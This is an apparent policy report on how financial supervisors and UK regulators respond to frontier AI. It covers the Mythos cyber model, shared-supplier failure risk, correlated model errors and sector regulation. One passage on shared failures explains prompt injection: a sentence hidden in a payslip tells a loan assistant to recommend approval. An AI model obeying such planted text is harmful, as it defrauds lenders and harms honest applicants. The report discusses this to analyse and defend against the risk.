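In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It also said that people now struggled to check, report and repair flaws as quickly as they were found.

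Access also depended on the US government, which later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October the company was again offering a Mythos model, version 5.1, to security professionals who qualified. A European bank that relies on an American model for its defence could therefore lose access to it through a US decision in which European supervisors have no part.

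### From "prepared" to new recovery plans

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the first public message to British banks, issued after the resilience group met in April, was that the financial services industry "is prepared for these developments". It came from the group's co-chairs, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the test results the Bank had published three months earlier, which described unpatched systems and passwords in spreadsheets.

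The co-chairs had a good reason to sound calm. One lesson of the 2024 stress test was that clear communication can stop an operational problem from turning into a loss of confidence. Supervisors who want to expose weaknesses without causing panic have to do some of that work in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reassuring statement reflects what the supervisors know.

On 15 May, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that current frontier models, the most advanced ones, could already outperform a skilled practitioner in cyber security, faster and at lower cost. They wanted firms to take active steps on governance and to be able to detect, contain and respond to faster attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

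The resilience group gave more specific advice in June. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) says banks might have to repair flaws within days instead of weeks. This is hard for a bank with old software, because a hurried update can cause an outage.

The regulators did not propose new AI rules, pointing to how quickly the technology was moving, according to *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026). For cyber defence this is a fairly good argument, since a bank must keep its systems secure whether a person or a model attacks them. But new rules could have required developers to warn supervisors about the next such model.

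Elsewhere, supervisors mostly gathered information. The Bank of England began simulating how such models could affect financial stability, and the ECB prepared questions for banks about their readiness, according to IT Brief UK. American examiners added AI to their routine questions over the summer.

By October the supervisors were more worried. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months. These accounts come from unnamed people, but the focus on recovery makes sense, because some attacks will succeed if attackers can find flaws faster than banks can repair them. The ECB's 2024 exercise had already assumed a successful attack.

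The same report mentioned a recent hack of South Korean banks. The American security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the attack. Limits on Mythos Preview could do little to stop an attacker who has other AI tools, and they cannot restrict tools made by another developer. The public explanation of AI's role came from a private security company, which is another sign that private companies hold much of the technical knowledge.

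### What supervisors know about AI

Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey that raised doubts about supervisors' readiness. It covered 628 organisations: 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 352 financial firms and 146 AI vendors. They answered between October 2025 and January 2026, so the survey describes the position before Mythos.

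The researchers asked the authorities how far they had adopted AI themselves. About 20% reported advanced use, meaning they were expanding it across the organisation or had already transformed their work with it, compared with 40% of financial firms. A further 33% of the authorities were running pilots, and 48% were still exploring AI or barely using it. Only 19% of the authorities were using or piloting AI in their work on cyber risk and operational resilience.

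The gap between supervisors and banks is probably smaller in rich countries than those headline figures suggest. The firms include many young financial technology companies, which adopt AI faster than banks. Among traditional financial institutions, 30% reported advanced use, compared with 33% of authorities in advanced economies and 10% of those in emerging and developing economies. The comparison is rough because the institutions came from countries at all income levels.

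Using AI also does not make a supervisor able to oversee it. A supervisor that summarises documents with a chatbot learns something about the chatbot's mistakes, but not how a bank's payment agent will behave. The survey's questions about data are more useful for judging whether supervisors can oversee AI. About 120 authorities answered them, and the percentages are rounded.

| What authorities collect data on | Collect it now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
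|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI firms use | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Fraud and disinformation that use AI | 9% | 42% | 50% |
| Discrimination or systematic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| AI pushing markets in the same direction | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Authorities collected especially little data on harm. Half of them ranked biased algorithms among the top five risks, but only one in twenty collected data on discrimination. Firms could not have supplied much, since 65% of those that answered did not check their models for bias. If the loan assistant treated one group of applicants worse than another, most supervisors would have to rely on complaints to find out.

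The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to particular countries because participation was voluntary, the answers were self-reported, and only two of the authorities were from North America. It is therefore of little use for judging the Federal Reserve or the OCC. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* connected the results with the new model, but the authorities had answered before they could have known about it. Some may have started collecting more data since then.

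The authorities mostly agree that they need to improve. When the researchers asked about priorities for overseeing AI, 79% chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments. Asked what held back their own use of AI, 48% named a lack of training and 47% a lack of talent. In a section it contributed on developing countries, the World Bank found that authorities in Africa had particular trouble attracting and keeping skilled staff.

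### Borrowed expertise

Financial authorities have turned to the UK AI Security Institute for knowledge of the models themselves. For example, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, relied on the institute's tests when it described the threat from frontier models in a bulletin.

The institute gave the models 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model had to find and exploit a flaw the institute had planted, then retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, did better, so supervisors could not treat the problem as limited to one company's product. Other models have since overtaken both.

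These results gave supervisors a comparison of models from two developers, made by a public body that sells none of them. Supervisors could not easily have produced it alone, and a briefing from Anthropic would naturally concentrate on its own model.

The institute's tests don't show whether a model that can find a planted flaw could also get through a particular bank's defences, and the institute does not supervise banks. The bank's supervisor knows which services matter and how customers would suffer if they failed, but needs help to judge the model. An attack exercise could combine the two kinds of knowledge. Anthropic lists penetration testing among the uses of Mythos, so accredited testers could attack a bank with the strongest available models while its supervisors watched. This would require little new law, at least in Britain and the EU, because the exercises already exist there.

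This kind of testing would do less for other uses of AI. Cyber security has professional testers, an accreditation system and a clear sign of failure, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a loan assistant gives good answers to every kind of applicant. Supervisors could borrow the method by hiring outsiders to question the assistant in secret, but they would first have to decide how many wrong answers are too many.

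### Cyber supervision and the six tests

Financial supervisors have their clearest system-wide view in cyber security. The 2024 stress test showed how one bank's decision to disconnect could affect others, and the resilience group let British regulators speak to the largest firms together. Their view of AI is much less complete, as only 18% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on dependence on outside AI suppliers.

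They also have good information about attacks on banks, although when a bank must report an attack depends partly on the bank's own judgement. They had no comparable right to information about Mythos. Anthropic chose which companies and officials to tell before its announcement, and in mid-May the FSB's members were still waiting for a briefing that the company was preparing.

Supervisors can have a bank's systems attacked in a test, read the full results and check that the bank fixes the weaknesses. Under DORA, European authorities can require such a test. But supervisors could not have required Anthropic to hand over its own results before the announcement, unless they had some other legal power over the company.

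Supervisors have a better record on expertise than their critics often acknowledge, but they rely on others for much of it. Hired testers break into the banks' systems, the NCSC tracks the attackers, and the AI Security Institute tests the models. Countries without such agencies, or without a market of skilled testers, will find the British arrangement hard to copy.

Supervisors have fairly strong powers to act over banks but almost none over developers. They can press a bank to repair its systems, but the same basic weaknesses recur, which suggests that they do not always press hard enough. No bank supervisor ordered Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the delay depended on the company's consent. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to wait until officials "have figured everything out", while the company said that it was waiting because better safeguards were needed.

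Authorities can do some tasks much faster than others. Bessent and Powell met the largest American banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and British officials began talks within five days. The British joint statement took more than five weeks, and the guidance on faster repairs took eight. An attack exercise takes most of a year. A bank that started one at the beginning of December 2025 would, on the usual timetable, have finished its scenarios about two weeks before the announcement. The testers could have added new intelligence during the attack phase, but a bank waiting for its next regular test might not face a test attack of this kind for years.

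## When many banks depend on the same AI models

An attack exercise can show how well one bank would cope with an intruder, but not whether several others would fail in the same week, because that depends on what the banks have in common. If they all rent the same general-purpose model, a fault that would be a minor problem at one bank could become a failure across all of them.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

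Suppose, for illustration, that ten banks each face a 2% chance per year of a serious model failure, such as a fraud-screening model that starts blocking honest customers' payments.

If each bank has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that exactly five of the ten banks fail in the same year is 252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks from ten. That is about 0.00007%, and including six or more failures barely changes it. A year with at least five failures would occur about once in 1.3 million years.

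Now suppose all ten banks use the same supplier, and any serious fault there reaches every customer. All ten fail together in 2% of years, or about once every 50 years.

Each bank's own risk is 2% in both situations. The situations differ in how the banks' risks are connected, so an examiner who studied one bank, however thoroughly, could not tell which situation it was in. The table adds two intermediate cases, where the banks divide as evenly as possible among two or three suppliers.

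| Number of suppliers | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Five or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 2% | 18% | 0.00007% | Practically zero |
| Three | 2% | 6% | 0.12% | 0.0008% |
| Two | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0.04% |
| One | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If ten banks use two suppliers instead of one, the chance that at least half of them fail doubles, but the chance that all of them fail falls to one-fiftieth of what it was. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many banks the economy can do without for a few days.

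A good safety record is also less reassuring when banks share a supplier. The chance that five years pass without a failure at any bank is 90% with one supplier and 36% with ten. A supervisor who relied on past incidents would probably worry more about the banks with separate suppliers.

Banks may have good reason to share a supplier, since a large developer might be much more reliable than each of ten small ones. If its yearly risk of failure were 0.5%, each bank would be four times safer than before, and every bank's managers would be right to choose it. But the chance of at least five failures in one year would also be 0.5%, several thousand times higher than with ten separate suppliers.

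Real banks fall between these extremes because they have their own controls and use models in different ways. But even a small shared risk matters. If only a tenth of each bank's 2% risk came from a fault common to all ten banks, the chance of five or more failures would still be about 0.2%.

### Four ways to fail together

The simplest risk is an outage. If the developer's servers or the cloud service they run on stops working, every bank that uses the model loses it within minutes. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the ten largest banks about past outages, its chair noticed that third-party risk was a recurring theme. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price swings. The paper is about investors in general rather than banks, but it suggests that losing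 one AI tool can already affect a market.

A security flaw can do more damage because an attacker can choose when to use it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone gives a model text that makes it ignore its instructions or reveal confidential information. A fraudster could hide a sentence in a payslip telling the loan assistant to recommend approval. If the trick worked at one lender, the fraudster could try it at every lender with the same model. Some lenders would have better filters than others, but none could repair the model itself.

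The developer can also change the model without the bank noticing, which is one way the loan assistant could start quoting wrong terms. Suppose thirty lenders each receive about 10 complaints a month about loan terms, and an update raises this to 13. Each lender's count normally varies by about 3 from month to month, so 13 would look ordinary. Across all thirty, complaints would rise from 300 to 390, far more than the normal variation of about 17. A supervisor who added them up could spot the problem in the first month.

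Members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts set up by the Bank of England and the FCA, also distinguished fast failures from slow ones. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their view that errors spreading gradually across firms "may only become apparent through cross-firm comparison".

Finally, models can make similar judgements even when they are working properly. If many funds ask similar models how to read a central bank's announcement, the funds may all sell the same bonds within seconds and push the price down further than the news justified. Banks using similar models could also all reject a person with an unusual work history, leaving the applicant unable to borrow even though each refusal might look reasonable to an examiner.

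凤凰网 describes a simulation at the Wharton business school in which AI traders that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to one another. This danger is probably limited for now, because JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

### How much British finance relies on outside AI

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

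Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. They provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that only about 7% of all systems were in this most important group. Important systems from outside suppliers therefore made up less than 4% of the total, but one system that screens payments can matter more than many that summarise meetings.

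The 53% figure does not show whether banks share suppliers, because it would be the same whether every system came from a different company or all came from one. The survey's 79% share for the three largest suppliers covers cloud and computing power, and those companies may host models from several developers. Even the 44% share of the top three model providers in the Bank of England's 2024 survey does not show how many banks used the same model for the same job.

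The 53% could also be too low. The Financial Stability Board found that firms classify models differently. A bank that buys and adapts a model may call the result "third-party" or "internally developed". Either way, the adapted model could still contain a fault from the original.

The survey is more informative about whether firms would notice a change. About 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they built themselves, more than three times the share who said so about systems from outside. Although 94% of those that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and the rest might learn about a bad update from their customers.

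Most firms still keep AI away from the riskiest decisions. DIGIT reports that 80% of full-survey respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year. These figures support the view that a shared model failure would not be catastrophic today.

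Firms expect the danger to grow. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% did so for the next one to three years. These are opinions from a fairly small group. Ten firms reported 43% of the AI systems, so the system counts mostly describe heavy users. The regulators warned that the survey was not a comprehensive assessment of the industry and that differences between the samples limit comparisons with 2024.

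The Bank of England has become more worried about the systemic risks of AI over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall of the FPC told MPs that these risks were hypothetical. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and were deepening connections across the system "through common technologies and providers".

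### What authorities can measure

The Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report on monitoring AI drew partly on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often.

The Financial Stability Board suggested that authorities could use information from firms to keep registers of critical AI services, count how many of these services depend on one provider or a group of connected providers, and record how many financial institutions use each popular model. The last count would help a supervisor estimate how closely the ten banks in the example resemble the one-supplier case.

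It is much harder to measure whether AI is pushing markets in one direction. The board said no direct indicators were available and there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect markets. If twenty funds sell the same shares on the same afternoon, a supervisor has to work out whether their models produced the same signal or their managers all read the same bad news.

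The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring, but few authorities were looking for any. The board's survey covered what authorities monitor, so it cannot show how likely a shared model failure is at any group of banks.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Banks that use models from different developers may still make similar judgements, because those models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that their mistakes often matched.

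One part of the research used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more answer choices, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

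Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A bank that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it hopes for.

However, comparing the models with random guessing makes their shared errors look more striking than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who take the same exam also fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

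They also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate real résumés. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% received none. Every firm was hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for it.

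Unlike the firms in this simulation, which have a limited number of interviews, a bank can lend to every good applicant. Banks also have repayment records that show whether their judgements were right. Because of these differences, the study suggests that changing models might not help a rejected borrower, but it gives no estimate of how many borrowers every bank would reject.

The simulation also gives a reason not to force banks to use different models. Firms collectively hired better candidates when they all used recent models than when they used a more varied mix. The recent models made more similar mistakes, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A supervisor who told some banks to use less popular models could make their lending worse.

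*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The paper cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' average correlation was almost the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

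If a bank averaged the forecasts of three equally good models whose errors were independent, the variance of the error, a standard measure of its spread, would fall by 67%. With a correlation of 0.77, it falls by only about 15%, so the bank would pay for three models and get little more information than from one.

Some of this correlation may come from the events themselves, because a surprising event will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures may also be based on easier or harder questions. A bank's model might use private customer data that no other bank has, which would make its errors less similar to those of other banks' models. GPT-4o is an old model, so neither study measures the models that banks are now buying.

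### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with all four kinds of shared failure.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it does not solve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare supplier | Outages | Similar mistakes in both models | Paying for and testing two models |
| An exit plan | A supplier that becomes unsafe or unavailable for a long time | Failures that spread within hours | Keeping another way to do the work |
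| An open-weight model, which the bank can download and run itself | Changes made without the bank's consent | Flaws that every copy contains | Running and updating the model |
| A system-wide stress test | Plans that work for one bank but not for all | Failures that the scenario leaves out | Staff time at many firms |
| A register of models | Finding the banks that a known fault affects | Different models that make the same mistakes | Keeping the register accurate and secure |

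A backup supplier is useful only if it has enough computing power and does not depend on the same cloud company as the main supplier. If nine banks name the same developer as their backup, each plan may look fine to an examiner, but the developer may not be able to serve all nine at once. A system-wide exercise could reveal this problem before an outage.

Many banks cannot simply replace the model, because they bought a finished product that contains it. The Bank of England reports that AI Consortium members informally surveyed their own contacts and found greater reliance on such software services. This finding fits the loan example, where the vendor would have to adapt its instructions to a different model before the bank could switch.

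An exit plan needs staff as well as contracts. A bank that has laid off most of its loan officers cannot quickly return to manual decisions. Keeping extra staff is expensive, though, and would be excessive for an AI tool that customers could easily manage without.

Open-weight models give a bank more control because the developer cannot withdraw or replace the bank's copy. But if researchers find a security flaw, the developer cannot repair every copy either. One bank might install a fix the same day while another takes months.

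Stress tests could also cover slow errors. A supervisor could send the same thousand invented loan applications to every large lender and compare the answers to see whether the lenders were turning away the same people, which a test of one bank cannot show. The supervisor would need to vary the applications and keep them secret, because banks might otherwise prepare for the test. The consortium's members favoured wargaming, in which participants work through possible failures together, over predicting a particular outcome.

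A register of the AI models banks use is probably the cheapest remedy to start with. The EU's contract registers already record suppliers, but a useful AI register would also need to list the developer, the model version, the hosting company, what the bank uses the model for and its fallback if the model fails. Vendors would have to pass on some of this information. The register would need good protection, because an attacker who had found a flaw in one model could use it to identify the banks that rely on that model.

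### Competition and switching

Sceptics reply that banks can choose among many models and switch if one becomes unreliable. In November 2026 the technology trade association techUK published a paper on how competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help British finance, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). techUK argues that financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have capability, control and choice (Wraight). Its paper is about sovereignty and growth, but the same reasoning applies to shared failures.

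Some evidence supports this view. The Financial Stability Board noted that new companies were offering more flexible options and that competition in hardware had increased. A bank that can credibly threaten to leave may also get better information from its supplier. But some technology companies supply both models and computing power, so a bank that switches models may still depend on the same company.

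In the ten-bank example, having three independent suppliers instead of one reduces the chance of five or more failures from 2% to 0.12%. If a tenth of each supplier's risk came from something they all shared, such as a cloud company, the chance would rise to about 0.3%, which is still much lower than with one supplier. The sceptics are therefore right that competition can greatly reduce the danger from outages.

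Switching suppliers is less useful against errors that nobody has noticed, because a bank has no reason to leave a supplier whose model seems to work well. Competition can also push banks towards the same product. If a new model is clearly better at spotting fraud, most banks will want it, and they may all switch and still depend on a single developer.

If the research on correlated errors also holds for banks, similar judgements are the risk of shared models that competition between developers does least to prevent. An applicant rejected using one developer's best model may get much the same answer from another's. Supervisors would need to test models on real banking tasks to find out, because counting suppliers would not show how similar their models' judgements are.

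### Shared failures and the six tests

Financial supervisors are better placed than any bank to form a system-wide view, because they can compare loan decisions that firms would never show each other. Few supervisors do this for AI yet, and those that did would still not see how AI is used outside finance.

Supervisors can legally obtain most of the information they need. They can ask every bank which models it uses, what it uses them for, and what it would do without them, but a bank may not know the answers. Britain's designated cloud companies could fill some of the gaps, but supervisors have no comparable access to most AI developers, and a voluntary survey of 196 firms is a poor substitute for a register.

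Supervisors should be able to acquire much of the expertise they need. Kim and colleagues took most of their data from answers that public leaderboards had already collected. Comparing banks' decisions on identical loan applications would take good statisticians and people who understand lending, and large financial supervisors already employ both. Finding out why two models make the same mistake would take much more specialised knowledge, and probably the developers' help.

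Supervisors' power to act is a harder problem, because every bank may have behaved sensibly. A supervisor can tell a bank to prepare a fallback, but would find it much more difficult to forbid a tenth bank from using a good model because nine others already use it. The 2026 rule on formal criticism would make this even harder for American examiners.

A supervisor can do little in the first few minutes of an outage, so banks need fallbacks that they have already tested together. Errors that build up slowly leave more time to respond. Monthly complaint figures might be enough to catch some of them, but annual surveys would usually be too late.

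## Britain's reliance on existing regulators, and the calls for a new one

Britain has no dedicated AI authority. Since 2023 its governments have relied on existing regulators, each working in its own field, which makes Britain the fullest trial of the sector approach outside finance. No single regulator looks at all the uses of a general-purpose model. A financial supervisor sees only how a bank uses the model behind its loan assistant, though the same model may also sort job applications and answer patients' questions. In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees found serious gaps in the approach, and one of them asked for a single AI regulator.

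### Why Britain did without an AI regulator

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in government, examined AI in public services and concluded that Britain did not need a new regulator. It wanted all regulators to adapt to AI in their own sectors, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported.

That conclusion came with a condition, which people who cite it tend to leave out. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports that the committee doubted whether regulators, with so little expertise in such a complex technology, could cope without guidance from a central body. The committee expected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to provide that guidance and to have a legal status that would protect its independence. The centre never got that status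 and ended up as a unit of the science ministry.

The government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made it official policy to rely on existing regulators. Its main argument was that risk depends on use. For example, a sentence invented by AI is more dangerous in a hospital discharge letter than in an advertisement, and a health regulator knows more about discharge letters than a general AI regulator would. Ministers also feared that a new body would duplicate or contradict existing rules. *AI Governance*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes their aim of avoiding "unnecessary blanket rules". Existing regulators could also start work at once, whereas a new one would have to wait for Parliament.

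The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Regulators had no legal duty to follow them. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer was still urging ministers to put principles for AI into statute (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

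Ministers never ruled out a law, but the government of the time set three conditions for one, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Existing safeguards would have to prove inadequate, with a targeted remedy available; ministers would have to doubt that every developer would keep its voluntary promises; and existing legal powers would have to be too weak for the risk. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee agreed that the sector approach was right, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but Gilbert + Tobin read the committee's report as a sign that the approach was unravelling.

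Labour won the election that July and promised a law for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, no bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In evidence published by UK Parliament in October 2025, a witness expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about systems already in use.

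### Thirteen regulators and a forum

Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. Three gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows how unequal the three are.

| Regulator | What it oversees | Resources and powers | An important limit |
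|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data in any industry, including data used to train models | New powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports | It cannot veto a new product |
| Ofcom | Online safety, broadcasting and other communications | About 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning | Some chatbots fall outside its online safety powers |
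| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination and human rights | A budget of £17.1 million, unchanged since 2012 | The Human Rights Act does not bind private companies |

Suppose the loan assistant's wrong terms came to light in Britain. The FCA would have the clearest authority to act, because the bank misled its customers. The ICO could ask how the bank used applicants' data. Self-employed people are not a protected group under equality law, so the EHRC could probably act only if the error fell more heavily on a group that is, such as women or an ethnic minority.

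Of these, the ICO has the best chance of reaching the developer. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, told the committee that its remit covers personal data from model training to the finished app. The ICO is also gaining the power to make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report, similar to the skilled-person reviews that financial regulators order. But if the wrong terms had nothing to do with personal data, the ICO would have little reason to get involved. Malcolm accepted that "open questions around foundation models" remained.

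Regulators coordinate mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the ICO, Ofcom and the competition regulator set up in 2020. The FCA joined the next year. The forum can commission joint research and help its members plan together, but it cannot compel any of them to change position. A House of Lords committee worried early on that the forum had no robust way to settle conflicts, and called it "a small step", according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*.

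Malcolm described one such conflict. Data protection law requires companies to use as little personal data as they can, but a model trained on less data may be more biased. A privacy regulator and an equality regulator could therefore give a bank opposite advice about the same training data. The EHRC is not a member of the forum, although it once worked with its members on a project about fairness in AI.

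### How the arrangement has worked

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that in 2012 the government considered £17.1 million the minimum the commission needed to perform its legal duties. The figure had not changed since, though she expected a small cost-of-living rise in the next financial year. She estimated that it had lost 35% of its value over ten years. On that estimate, the commission would need about £26 million to match the original value of £17.1 million, and it has also taken on new duties.

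On discrimination, Stephenson said the problem was "less about powers" than about capacity. The EHRC can demand the data behind a system that seems to treat people unfairly, but it has the resources to do so only occasionally. It supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. Without the commission's help, he could not have afforded to go to court.

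The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its 2025 spending review, but it did not do so with the EHRC. In 2024 the previous government announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, which would come to less than £800,000 each if 13 regulators shared it equally. Ofcom's 60 specialists show that a well-funded regulator can build expertise, so the EHRC's difficulties are not an argument against the sector approach itself. But the approach requires the government to fund expertise at each regulator, and it has not done so evenly.

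Some uses of AI have no sector supervisor. Stephenson gave the example of child benefit, where the tax authority, HMRC, tried to identify parents who were still claiming after leaving the country, but 63% of those it picked out had not left for good. Some might have flown out and come home across the Irish land border, and others might never have taken the flight. No regulator licenses and examines the benefits system in the way the PRA examines a bank. The same is true of most employers that use AI to choose whom to interview.

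The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended the approach three weeks later. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that the law should treat AI like any other statistical method, with the same duties and liability, and that it was better to identify a particular harm and regulate that. He cited online safety as evidence. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users interact with one another, so some AI chatbots could fall outside it. The government noticed the gap and asked Parliament for the power to close it.

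This is a fair example of the sector approach correcting itself. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether anyone had looked for such gaps across all regulators, as her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen a single review covering all regulators, and he could not say whether those outside his department had each done their own. The government had found the online safety gap in his portfolio, where campaigners and bereaved families were pressing for action. A gap in a field with less public pressure might go unnoticed for much longer.

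### When a general chatbot gives medical advice

Stephenson called healthcare well regulated, which is true of products that companies sell as medical. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, these include software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The evidence of that intention is the maker's label, instructions and advertising.

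If a company builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model and tells hospitals that the tool can assess chest pain, the tool is a medical device. The company must have evidence that the tool is safe and works as claimed, and must report serious incidents to the MHRA.

Suppose a patient at home describes the same chest pain to an all-purpose chatbot that runs on the same model. The answer could be identical. But the developer sells the chatbot as a general assistant and perhaps warns users not to rely on it for medical advice, so it is probably not a medical device. The MHRA wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to count as a device if its developer made no medical claims. A model adapted or promoted for medical use probably would count.

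The rule is sensible for most products, since the MHRA could not approve every book and website that people consult about their health. It fits a general-purpose model less well. The developer may know from its records that many people ask about symptoms, but its marketing matters more in law than those records do. If a doctor relies on the chatbot, the hospital and the doctor's professional regulator can at least hold the doctor responsible, but when a patient uses it at home, there is no professional to hold responsible.

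In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. One possible remedy would be to count foreseeable medical use as part of a product's purpose. The MHRA would then oversee a general-purpose model because of one of its many uses, and the regulators of financial advice and legal services could claim oversight on the same grounds. The developer might soon have to give several regulators different evidence about one product, which is the duplication the white paper was meant to prevent.

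The example also complicates a popular argument for a new regulator. Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared AI to medicines and said that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet. The comparison with medicines works for the triage tool because its maker names a condition and the regulator can ask for evidence from patients who have it. A general-purpose model has no such list of conditions, so an authority that had to approve one would need to decide what to test, and could hardly test every use.

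### What the two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. Its members complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that use their models, though these companies are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A small bank that accepts a developer's standard contract is in a similar position.

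In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a single, independent regulator. The regulator would take complaints about AI from the public, set codes of practice, require transparency and punish companies that broke the rules. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. Everyone in the supply chain would have duties that depended on their role and on the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and some uses would be illegal. The committee would also ban the development of systems so powerful that they could cause very serious harm and escape human control.

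The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more concerned with the developers. It began hearing evidence on 13 October, when former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out five weeks later and identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. The right-hand column below shows what existing bodies can already do about each.

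| Gap the committee found | What existing bodies can do |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Each regulator can set limits in its own field |
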